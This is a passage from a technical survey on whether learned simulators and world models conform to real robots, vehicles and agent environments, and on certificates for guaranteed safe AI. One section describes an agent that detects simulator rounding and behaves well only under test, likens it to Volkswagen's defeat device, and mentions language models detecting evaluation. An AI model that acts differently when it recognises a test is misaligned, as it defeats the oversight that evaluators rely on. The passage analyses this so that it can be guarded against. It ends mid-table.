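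If the weights are unknown, testers have to estimate them. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a classifier that uses a trace's STL robustness to predict a set of possible labels, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true one. It estimates each trace's weight by comparing how densely the test data and a small set of deployment data surround the trace, and it caps extreme weights. The exact guarantee requires the true weights, so it is only approximate with estimated ones. The method also assumes that deployment produces no traces that were impossible under the test conditions.

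A robust bound doesn't need weights, but it does need a limit on how far the distribution can move. If the new distribution of traces is within total variation distance ρ of the old one, a bound that covered 95% of traces still covers at least 95% − ρ. The coupling argument from the simulation lemma gives ρ. If the new policy's action differs from the old one's with probability at most 0.001 in every situation, then ρ is at most 0.05 after 50 steps, and the coverage is at least 90%. Keeping the trained policy close to the original, which *PlayWorld* recommends to prevent exploitation, would also keep the bound useful, but a policy that has learned something new will usually be too far from the original for this to work.

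### An agent that can tell the model from the real system

Even a very accurate model may differ from reality in some small detail that an agent can observe. Suppose the cart's simulator reports distances rounded to the centimetre, and the real sensor reports them to the millimetre. The readings never differ by more than 5 millimetres. If a policy brakes only when its first ten readings are all whole centimetres, the simulated cart always stops, but the real one almost always hits the barrier.

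No tolerance in metres, however small, rules this out. The bound in *On Training in Imagination* requires a policy that reacts smoothly to the state, but a difference of one millimetre can completely change this policy's action. A bound on the gap helps only if the designer has checked the policy against every disturbance within the bound. The braking policy would fail that check because some disturbances change a distance from a whole number of centimetres to a fractional one. Running the policy in the simulator and adding a safety margin would not reveal the problem.

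A small total variation distance does protect against such a policy. If the distributions of everything the agent observes are within 0.05 of each other under every policy, no behaviour differs in probability by more than 0.05. This condition is very strict for sensor data, and the two kinds of rounding already violate it.

Some definitions of a good model deliberately ignore such details. Dann and colleagues describe a room where a television shows static, and argue that a model without the static is perfect for their purposes because every policy has the same value in it as in the real room. This is true of policies that ignore the television, but a policy that behaves well only without static would look safe in the model and fail in the room.

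An agent can behave this way without being designed to deceive. If developers train it partly in a simulator and partly on the real machine, and an exploit earns rewards only in the simulator, the agent can learn to use the exploit whenever it observes the simulator's rounding. Testing the final policy on the real cart would reveal the difference in behaviour, provided the test looks like ordinary use. Volkswagen's software ran on a real car and still detected the laboratory test. AI developers have also reported signs that some language models detect when they are being evaluated.

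Testers can remove a known difference between simulated and real observations by passing both through the same filter, for example by rounding the real readings to the centimetre if the simulated ones are already rounded. They can also add noise, which turns closeness in metres into closeness in total variation. If the readings differ by at most 5 millimetres whatever the agent does, and each one receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, then after 50 readings the agent can tell simulator from reality at most 64% of the time. The noise makes the agent's sensing worse, and it hides the difference less well as observations accumulate. After 10,000 readings, or a single camera image with that many pixels, the agent could tell the two apart almost every time despite the same noise.

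## Measured fidelity of learned simulators and world models

Researchers commonly check whether a learned simulator ranks policies in the same order as real-world tests do. A correct ranking helps developers choose between policies, but it does not show how far each simulated success rate is from the real one, and a guarantee can transfer to the real system only if that difference is small.

### Engineered models of vehicles, turbines and robots

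Engineers tested handwritten models for conformance before learned simulators became common. *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* (Hartung, Hess and colleagues, 2017) describes how the UnCoVerCPS project tested models of two vehicles, a wind turbine and a robot. In the project's main test, a recording conforms if the model can reproduce it using only disturbances and sensor errors within stated limits. Suppose a model of a cart assumes that the brakes slow it at 1 metre per second squared, give or take 0.1. A recording that the model can reproduce only with a deceleration of 1.15 does not conform. The engineer must then improve the equations, or widen the limits only as far as the recordings require.

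The result also depends on which inputs the engineers give the model. If they use the commands sent to the vehicle, the test covers the steering and brake mechanisms. If they use the steering and braking that the vehicle actually produced, the test is easier to pass but cannot reveal errors in the model of those mechanisms.

This relation is the matching formula applied to recorded traces. It contains no probabilities, so it is neither of the two probabilistic definitions. Rausch and Oehlerking (2018), in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, explain that measurements of a physical system can refute conformance but never prove it. The project therefore used a search program to pick inputs likely to expose a disagreement. The guarantee that Lützow and colleagues later gave for an industrial robot adds a probability that the model covers a new test case.

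### Robot policies inside video models

A video world model takes camera images and a robot's planned movements and generates the images that should follow. To evaluate a policy, researchers give it a real starting image and let it choose an action. The world model generates the next images, the policy responds to them, and the cycle repeats. A person or an AI model then judges from the finished video whether the robot completed the task.

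Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, compared simulated and real success rates for eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy. They simulated the runs with the video model Veo 2, which they had trained further on robot recordings. A two-armed robot attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each run lasted 8 seconds, and people judged the videos. Ranking the policies by simulated success rate was accurate, and the simulated rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were lower.

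Other groups have made similar comparisons. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compares six policies on the same 90 real sessions. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) uses three policies and three tasks, and *PlayWorld* covers policies with a wide range of success rates. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tests six world models against a humanoid robot that swept up trash and collected clothes.

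| Study | Policies | Real runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choromanski and colleagues | 8 | More than 1,600, including altered scenes | Accurate ranking, success rates too low |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 | 540 | Correlation 0.983, MMRV 0.002 |
| *PlayWorld* | Several | 20 per policy | Correlation 0.877 |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 3 | 45 | Better correlation than an earlier model, tasks too easy |
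| Zhang and colleagues | 4 per task | 400 | Frequency of each failure type wrong by 9 to 24 points on average |

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious a model's ranking errors are. A policy's violation is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy the model ranks on the wrong side of it. MMRV is the average of these violations over all policies, so a perfect ranking scores 0.

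Small samples make some of these results less certain than they look. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.983 from six policies has a 95% interval from about 0.85 to 0.998. Ten successes in 20 real runs are compatible with a success rate from 27% to 73%, and three successes in five runs are compatible with a rate from 15% to 95%.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* also replays the actions recorded in each real session, so the policy never reacts to the generated images and the feedback errors described earlier cannot arise. The actions may also reveal the outcome, since a robot that has dropped an object often reaches for it again. The high correlation is therefore good evidence that the model can predict recorded runs, but weaker evidence that it would stay accurate with a policy acting freely inside it.

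*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to paired-trace conformance. Its benchmark contains 2,989 paired trajectories from eight real tasks, about half with the robot controlled by a policy and half with it controlled by a person. Annotators compare each generated run with the real run that started from the same scene. They give 3 points for the right outcome in a convincing video, 2 for the right outcome in a flawed one, 1 for a wrong outcome in a stable video, and 0 for a wrong outcome in a video that has broken down.

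The share of runs that score at least 2 points estimates how often a pair agrees on the outcome. If pairs disagree at most 10% of the time, the two success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. An average score does not guarantee this, because an average of 2 could mean that every outcome is right, or that two thirds of the runs score 3 and the rest score 0.

### A perfect ranking with every success rate wrong

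Suppose a world model overstates every policy's success rate by 30 percentage points.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success rate | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% |
| Simulated success rate | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |

The correlation is exactly 1 and MMRV is 0, but the model does not conform for any of these policies unless c is above 0.3. A developer who releases every policy that succeeds in at least 90% of simulated runs would release E, which fails in more than a third of real runs.

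A model can also conform while ranking policies in the wrong order. If four policies have real success rates of 90%, 91%, 92% and 93%, and the model gives 93%, 92%, 91% and 90%, the correlation is −1. But no rate is wrong by more than 3 points, so the model conforms at c = 0.05. If every simulated rate is within c of the real one, two policies can swap places only when their real rates differ by less than 2c. Conformance therefore limits how serious a ranking error can be and keeps MMRV below 2c, but no value of MMRV limits c.

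Errors vary from policy to policy, which makes them harder to correct than a constant, known error of 30 points would be. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) introduced the method now called WorldGym in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*. They compared a video model with LIBERO, a conventional robot simulator that stood in for reality. They tested one policy on four groups of tasks, then added random noise to its actions.

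| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in the video model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, "Spatial" tasks | 91% | 69% | −22 |
| Original policy, "Object" tasks | 72% | 56% | −16 |
| Original policy, "Goal" tasks | 56% | 28% | −28 |
| Original policy, "Long" tasks | 47% | 16% | −31 |
| Slight noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% | +41 |
| Moderate noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% | +22 |
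| Strong noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% | +12 |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that the video model ranks the task groups and the three noisy policies correctly. However, it does not separate the original policy from the noisy ones. Averaged over the four groups, the original policy succeeds in about 67% of LIBERO runs and 42% of runs in the video model. With slight noise, the policy succeeds in 9% and 50%, respectively. The standard error of the 50% estimate is 15 points, so the noisy policy's lead in the model could be chance. But the model does not reproduce the original policy's lead of more than 50 points in LIBERO.

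The video model's training data included some runs of the original policy, and the model tended to show success when the actions were unfamiliar. A correction fitted to the original policy would raise all the simulated success rates and increase the errors for the noisy policies. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also warns that agreement depends on the policies tested.

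Some of the error can come from the judge. In the same study, the language model GPT-4o recognised only 81% of the successes in one set of real robot recordings. If people judged the real runs and GPT-4o judged the simulated ones, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time could appear to succeed only about 65% of the time in a perfect world model. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats the WorldGym test with a newer judge, Claude Opus 5.5, but takes the real success rates from an earlier publication. This design allows a comparison of success rates but not of individual pairs of runs.

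Correlations also depend on which results researchers pool. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 over 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty in the simulator RoboTwin. Zhang and colleagues tested seven other models in RoboTwin, and the best had an average correlation of 0.60. They compared five policies within each task, whereas a correlation pooled across tasks, like *DreamTrue*'s, also reflects how well a model predicts which tasks are hard. In addition, *DreamTrue* replays given actions, while the policies in the other study reacted to the generated images.

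*DreamTrue* reports the size of its errors, which is useful for judging conformance. Its training method reduced the average error in success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 points. At least one of the 24 errors must be at least that large, so the observed rates do not all agree to within 5 points. The average bias is only 0.4 points because overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel.

### Agreement on how a policy fails

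Developers also use simulators to find out what to repair. Zhang and colleagues labelled each failure as a planning error, such as choosing the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping it. "The run does not end in a planning failure" is a requirement, so the simulator's error in how often it holds is a difference in satisfaction probability. This study comes closest to testing satisfaction-probability conformance, although it averages the differences rather than checking the largest against a tolerance.

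On the humanoid robot, the best model's average error was 9 points. Even a perfect model would have some error, because 50 real runs and 50 simulated ones differ by chance. If each type of failure occurred in a quarter of runs, and the runs were independent, chance alone would produce an average error of about 7 points. The best models may therefore be nearly right about failure frequencies on the two tasks. The worst model's error of 24 points is far too large for chance to explain.

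The world models were less accurate on RoboTwin. Zhang and colleagues ran the same policies in the simulator twice to measure chance variation. The two sets of runs differed by 6 points on average, while the world models were off by 16 to 34 points.

A world model's error in a policy's overall success rate can be much smaller than its error in how often the policy fails at each stage. In a RoboTwin task in which the robot sorts blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of runs and while placing a block in 16%. In a world model called DreamDojo, those rates were 6% and 46%. The policy's total failure rate differed by only 12 points, at 88% in RoboTwin and 76% in DreamDojo. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would probably work on placing blocks, when the policy's main problem was grasping them.

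### Long runs, contact and unfamiliar scenes

Generated video becomes less accurate the longer it runs. Ma and colleagues measured this over 40 seconds using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls by 10 decibels when the mean squared pixel error grows tenfold. For a video model called SVD, the ratio fell from 14.1 decibels in the first 8 seconds to 6.9 in the last 8, so the error grew about fivefold. For a model with an added memory of earlier frames, the ratio fell only from 19.8 to 17.4. The Veo study used 8-second runs. Choromanski and colleagues describe consistent video of a minute or more as a goal not yet reached.

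Contact between objects is another weak point. In one Veo video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling a different one. In a video from Quevedo and colleagues, an orange disappeared. Such an error may change few pixels, but it can determine whether the robot completes the task. In Quevedo and colleagues' data, mean squared pixel error had a correlation of only about 0.4 with people's judgements of whether a generated video matched the real one.

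Pixel error is therefore a poor distance for paired-trace conformance. The transfer theorem requires close traces to have similar scores, but the average pixel error between two videos can be tiny even though the robot holds the orange in only one of them. Distances between object positions would work better, provided testers can extract those positions reliably. Other image measures can reward the wrong behaviour. Ma and colleagues found that models with steadier backgrounds tended to have lower outcome scores, because a frozen video that ignores the robot's actions has a perfectly steady background.

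Small changes to a scene can also expose errors in world models. Zhang and colleagues searched RoboTwin for pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed sharply, then ran the policy in seven world models. In 95% of the comparisons, the world model understated the difference. In one case, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Each success rate came from just ten runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

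Choromanski and colleagues had better results with altered scenes. They edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a distracting toy or a new object to pick up, then built matching scenes in the laboratory. For their strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would hurt performance the most and distracting toys the least. The correlation over these conditions was 0.86. All the policies had low success rates with new objects, so that condition gave less evidence of how well the model ranks them.

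None of these studies has enough real runs to check the probability of a rare accident. A limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 failure-free runs for a single policy, and even the Veo study had fewer runs than that across all its policies. A world model can still help to find rare hazards. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with possible dangers and looked for unsafe behaviour. In one, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. They then reproduced the behaviour with a real robot and props. The real run is evidence of the hazard whether or not the world model conforms to the real system. Conformance matters when the search finds no hazard and a developer wants to conclude that the policy is safe.

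### Learned driving simulators

Developers also propose learned simulators for testing automated cars. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* lists policy evaluation among the uses of GAIA-3, a world model for driving. It also describes OmniDreams, which generates what a car's sensors would record while a conventional simulator, AlpaSim, simulates the traffic and physics. Published measurements of how well such models match real driving are hard to find.

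For a combined system like OmniDreams, testers would have to check the images and the traffic separately, because realistic images do not make the simulated drivers realistic. Recordings of real traffic can only partly check the simulated traffic, since they show how other drivers responded to the recorded car. If the policy under test brakes earlier than that car did, the recording doesn't show what the driver behind would have done.

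### Traces, requirements and distances for text

Agents built on language models often act by writing messages and calling software tools, for example to look up an order. The trace of such an agent is the ordered list of messages, tool calls and tool results, together with the contents of any database they change. Time in the trace is measured in turns rather than seconds.

Requirements on text can still use the temporal operators, as in "The agent does not issue a refund until it has checked the order number." Most such conditions are either true or false, so they have no useful robustness. Requirements about numbers are an exception. If refunds must not exceed 100 dollars, a refund of 80 dollars has a robustness of 20. Satisfaction-probability conformance needs no change for text, because it uses only the probability that a requirement holds.

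Paired-trace conformance needs a measure of distance between traces, and word overlap is a poor one. "We have refunded $50" and "We have refunded $500" are nearly identical as text but have very different consequences, while "Your money is on its way back" means much the same as the first sentence and shares almost no words with it. A better distance would count any difference in a tool's inputs or in the database as large and give less weight to differences in wording. Giving wording less weight is still risky, because a language model may respond differently to two sentences that mean the same thing.

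A detector can also measure fidelity. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a tool result came from a real tool or from another language model, with about half the results from each. This is the guessing game described earlier for total variation. If the detector were right 70% of the time, the total variation distance between real and simulated results would be at least 0.4. Accuracy no better than chance is only weak evidence of fidelity, since a better detector might tell the results apart.

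### Simulated customers compared with people

In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, one language model acts as the agent and another as the customer. The agent passes if it leaves the database in the expected state and its messages contain the required information. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the customer's role in 165 airline and retail tasks. Three separate groups covered every task. The researchers then ran the same tasks with the same agent and 31 simulated customers.

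The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose language models that simulated customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving complete information at the start, staying polite and rarely complaining about its mistakes. The table compares people with one simulated customer, GPT-4o.

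| Share of the customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Despite these differences, GPT-4o came closest of the main simulators to people's results on task success. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the absolute differences in success rate. The average was 9.6 points between GPT-4o and people, and 8.1 points between two groups of people. GPT-4o was almost as close to people as they were to each other on the requirement "the agent succeeds", but it was wrong by 34 points on "the customer's turn is polite".

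People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes. A simulator could therefore conform on the benchmark's requirement without showing how often customers get what they want.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 18 of the retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The tasks were chosen by how often the agent succeeded with a simulated customer, with three tasks at each of six rates from 0% to 100%, so its average with the simulated customer was 50%. With the American participants, it succeeded in 45.2% of conversations. The two averages differ by about 5 points, but the average absolute difference across the six levels was 15.1 points. On the tasks where the agent never succeeded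 with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

Part of this pattern may come from how the researchers chose the tasks. They estimated each simulated success rate from five runs and used those same runs to sort the tasks. A task with a true simulated success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of five failures in a row, which would place it in the 0% group. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging difficulty over all their simulators.

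Differences between groups of people are harder to explain this way, because everyone worked from the same set of tasks. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated average, but with only 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulator that conforms for one population may not conform for another, so a conformance claim has to treat the people who will use the agent as part of the system. Among the 31 language models that Zhou and colleagues tested, greater general ability did not reliably make a model more like a person, though newer models may imitate customers better.

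### Simulated tools compared with real ones

A software tool, unlike a customer, can be reset, so simulated and real runs can be closely paired. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares simulated and real versions of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them successful. Before each comparison, the researchers put the simulator into the state the real tool had been in. Simulators built from observations of the tools' behaviour scored about three times as high on two measures of text similarity as simulators built only from documentation. The documentation-only simulators tended to give generic error messages instead of the server's specific codes. Both measures compare wording, so they can miss a difference like the one between the 50-dollar and 500-dollar refunds, and they do not support transfer by themselves.

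*Gecko* (2026) measures whether simulated tool results support the right verdict on a task. A language model judged whether an agent had succeeded, using either real or simulated tool results. It recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and 87.5% of failures in both cases. For an agent that really succeeds 80% of the time, the judge would report a success rate of about 80% with real tools and about 76% with simulated ones. The difference on this single requirement is small, though it would grow for agents that succeed more often.

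*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests one step at a time. A language model receives the state of an environment and an action, and must predict the new state and the tool's response. A program then checks the prediction. Prediction errors accumulate over a run, as they do in a world model. The reference is a program rather than a live service, so the result measures only how well the language model imitates that program.

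### Writing these comparisons in HyperPSTL

None of the studies described here tests a learned world model against a HyperSTL or HyperPSTL formula, although HyperPSTL could express many of their comparisons. Each trace would need a label for the policy that produced it, in addition to the label for model or system. Let p(m, A) be the probability that policy A succeeds in the model and p(s, A) the probability that it succeeds in the real system. For two policies A and B, the formulas are:

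- Conformance for policy A: | p(m, A) − p(s, A) | < c
- Correct ranking of A and B: p(m, A) < p(m, B) if and only if p(s, A) < p(s, B)

The ranking formula is a hyperproperty too, but it has no tolerance, so it is hard to test when two policies are nearly equal. If their real success rates are 70% and 72%, a tester needs about 2,800 real runs of each policy to have a 50% chance of establishing, with 95% confidence, which is better. Estimating one policy's success rate to within 10 points takes about 100 runs.

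## What a certificate for a world model could state

A proof that an AI system is safe applies only to the environment that the world model describes, so researchers need a world model they can rely on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan with three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which outcomes are acceptable, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model. The verifier may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Specifications can be temporal-logic formulas or hyperproperties.

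Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance for very capable systems. Testers can miss a failure, and a system might behave well just because it recognises the test. Conditions can also change after testing. If an automated car drives a million miles without help, it probably fails less than once per million miles, but that may stop being true if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

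### What the proof asks of the model

The definition requires the world model to include every future effect of the AI system that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should include too much rather than too little. This is close to the matching formula with a tolerance of zero, in which every trace of the real system must also be a trace of the model. Extra traces in the model do not harm safety, but they make a proof harder to find. As in the tests of vehicle models described earlier, recordings can refute this containment but never prove it.

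Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if developers succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can check against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
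| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The video models that robotics researchers use are at level 1. Nobody can read such a model to see what it assumes, so comparing it with reality is the main way to check it. Models at levels 2 and 3 need this comparison too, because experts can approve the right equation for a cart's braking and still have the wrong friction coefficient.

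Small errors matter more as the proof covers more time. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in it for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which matches Bian and Abate's bound. To keep this bound at 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Even if every error were visible, testers would need about 300,000 independent steps without an error to establish that limit at 95% confidence.

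The tolerance of a conformance test similarly limits what a proof about the model can guarantee about the real system. Suppose engineers prove that the simulated cart never hits the barrier, and the simulator conforms to the real cart with tolerance c = 0.05. The real cart may still hit the barrier in almost 5% of runs, and no improvement to the proof can reduce that figure.

### The state of the programme in late 2026

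AI has made proofs much easier to produce. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) relays a report that Google DeepMind researchers used AI agents in a four-week project to prove several security guarantees of the protocol behind the Signal messaging app. The tool also found the known flaws in old versions and showed that no proof was possible for them. Cryptographers can write down exactly what a protocol does and what an attacker may try, but nobody has an exact description of a physical environment such as a warehouse floor.

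The main public programme for guaranteed safe AI has also moved towards software. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, supports it with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which would check its outputs against such guarantees.

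ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains the first change of direction. The programme was about to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. David Dalrymple, then its director, stopped the selection because general AI models seemed likely to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for the team went to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs.

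In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical machinery, and prioritised cybersecurity. It now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the new director, Ammann, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will end in late 2027.

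The shift only postpones the hardest questions about world models. The toolkit is still meant to handle random and physical systems, and ARIA let the physical projects it had already funded continue to their planned end. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

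Other researchers are working on the models themselves. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and notes that they remain hard to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model while building a simplified symbolic version of it for proofs. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, cautions that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. Errors can also enter through an agent's memory, planning or execution of actions, or through later updates to the model.

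### The dispute over whether such models are possible

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software would rarely have accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive a strong guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals would need knowledge of biology far beyond the state of the art. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, calls these the two most substantial critiques.

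Part of the disagreement is about how strong the guarantee has to be. Dickson describes advocates as promising failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replies that the specification can contain probabilities, so the aim is a known limit on the risk. This answers the complaint about zero failure rates, but the limit still depends on the model's accuracy.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee where knowledge is poor. They also argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second argument is less convincing, because the AI system only has to predict the results of its own plan, while the verifier's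 model has to cover everything that could go wrong. The system's knowledge may also sit in a neural network that nobody can audit, which would put it at level 1.

They add that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is true, but some strategies require more assumptions than others. A test on the real cart requires future floors to resemble the tested ones. A proof requires that too, unless its model covers the new floors, and it also requires a correct description of how the cart and floor interact.

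People are especially hard to model. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could construct a model that safely covers all of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to give each person a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and to require safety under all of them. It is hard to decide how large this set should be. No braking policy is safe if the set allows a worker to step in front of the cart at any moment, but if the set excludes that behaviour, the proof no longer applies when someone does it.

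Another commenter on the same post considers useful models of this kind infeasible. The commenter also says a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor the system in operation, but this goes too far, because a proof that relies on a model holds only while the model is accurate, and a monitor can check for signs that it no longer is. But the monitor must detect this in time, and the system needs a safe alternative because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

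### A certificate for the cart

A certificate based on sampling would be more modest than the proof that Dalrymple and colleagues want. Suppose an engineer compares a simulator with the real cart in 700 real runs, having run the simulator so often that its own probabilities are almost exactly known. The largest observed gap between the two distributions of stopping positions is 0.04. The certificate could then contain these lines:

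| Line | Entry | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system | Simulator version 12 and one type of cart with standard brakes | Version records and a random choice of carts |
| Policies | Braking policy version 3 | Real runs of this policy only |
| Conditions | Start 10 metres from the barrier at 4 metres per second, on the floors of one warehouse in autumn | Random choice of times and places during the test, assumption afterwards |
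| Observations | Distance to the barrier, ten times a second until the cart stops | Calibrated sensors, and the assumption that nothing important goes unrecorded |
| Requirements | "Stops at least d metres short of the barrier", for every d | The engineer's choice before the test |
| Tolerance | Probabilities differ by less than 0.1 | The observed gap plus a sampling margin of 0.051 |
| Confidence | 95%, with one planned look at the data | The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, if the runs are independent |
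| Expiry | Six months, or earlier after a monitor's alarm or any change to the policy, simulator, brakes or floor | Engineering judgement |

If the simulated cart stops in time in 98% of runs, the certificate supports the conclusion that the real cart does so in more than 88%. A certificate for paired-trace conformance would instead give a distance on the requirements line and ε and δ on the tolerance line. It would also have to describe how the engineer paired the runs.

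Sampling establishes the tolerance at the stated confidence, but only if the other lines of the certificate are correct. It can also test some of the assumptions, such as the absence of wear and the independence of the runs. Runs in autumn cannot show that the floor will be the same in winter, however many there are, and ordinary test runs cannot show how the policy would behave if it could tell a test from normal use.

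The policies line matters most for a world model, because developers want to use the model to try out new policies. There are several ways to extend it:

- **A list of policies.** With ten policies and the permitted error divided equally among them, an observed gap of 0.04 requires about 830 real runs per policy, or 8,300 in all. A single policy needs 513.
- **Policies close to the tested one.** By the coupling argument used earlier, a slightly changed policy can shift the success rate by up to 0.05 over 50 decisions. This can happen both in the simulator and in reality, so the tolerance grows from 0.1 to 0.2.
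- **Every policy.** This requires a bound on the model's error for every state and action, which is the aim of the gap functions in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*.

### Assuming a limit on the gap

Developers who only want to know how well a particular policy works do not need a certificate for the world model. They can certify the policy's real performance directly and use the simulator to reduce the number of real runs.

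*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) uses simulated runs alone to derive upper bounds on a policy's average cost, failure probability, value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk. The bounds hold for any number of runs above a stated minimum and for any kind of simulator, including a learned world model. The basic version assumes that the simulator reproduces the real system's randomness exactly, which the paper acknowledges is never true in practice.

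They therefore also study a simulator with a limited error. Its error, α, is the largest amount by which it overstates the probability that the cost stays below any given level, so the real failure probability can exceed the simulated one by at most α. This error is the one-sided version of the gap that Wang and colleagues test.

Suppose the simulated cart hits the barrier in 10 of 1,000 runs. The 95% upper limit on its failure probability is about 1.7%, so with α = 0.05 the limit for the real cart is 6.7%. Observing 1,000 failures in 100,000 simulated runs would lower the real cart's limit only to about 6.1%, because the limit depends mostly on α. Simulated runs provide no evidence about α. If the true gap is 0.1, the real cart may fail more often than the limit allows.

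The cart's certificate could supply the missing number. It limits the gap to 0.1 at 95% confidence. The simulated failure rate also has a 5% chance of error, so the combined bound of 11.7% holds with 90% confidence. As with transfer in general, using the real runs directly would give a tighter limit, so going through the certificate makes sense only when it already exists or has other uses.

Vincent and colleagues tested their basic bounds on simulated robots, including a four-legged one, using the same simulator as a stand-in for the real system. The bounds held at least as often as guaranteed, which confirms the statistics but provides no evidence about a physical robot. The researchers also showed that the bounds need a correction when a developer selects the best of several policies. That correction accounts for lucky samples but not for policies that score well because of the simulator's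 errors.

### Paired trials and prediction-powered inference

SureSim, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measures the simulator's error instead of assuming a limit on it. It uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. In its simpler, two-stage form it works as follows:

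1. Draw a small set of test conditions at random, and run the policy under each of them both in reality and in the simulator.
2. Average the differences between the real and simulated scores. This average is the correction.
3. Draw many more conditions from the same distribution, and run the policy under them in the simulator only.
4. Add the correction to the average score from these extra simulations.

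For the cart, suppose the engineer records the dampness of the floor in 100 real runs and reproduces each run in the simulator.

| | Simulated cart stops in time | Simulated cart hits the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Real cart stops in time | 89 | 1 |
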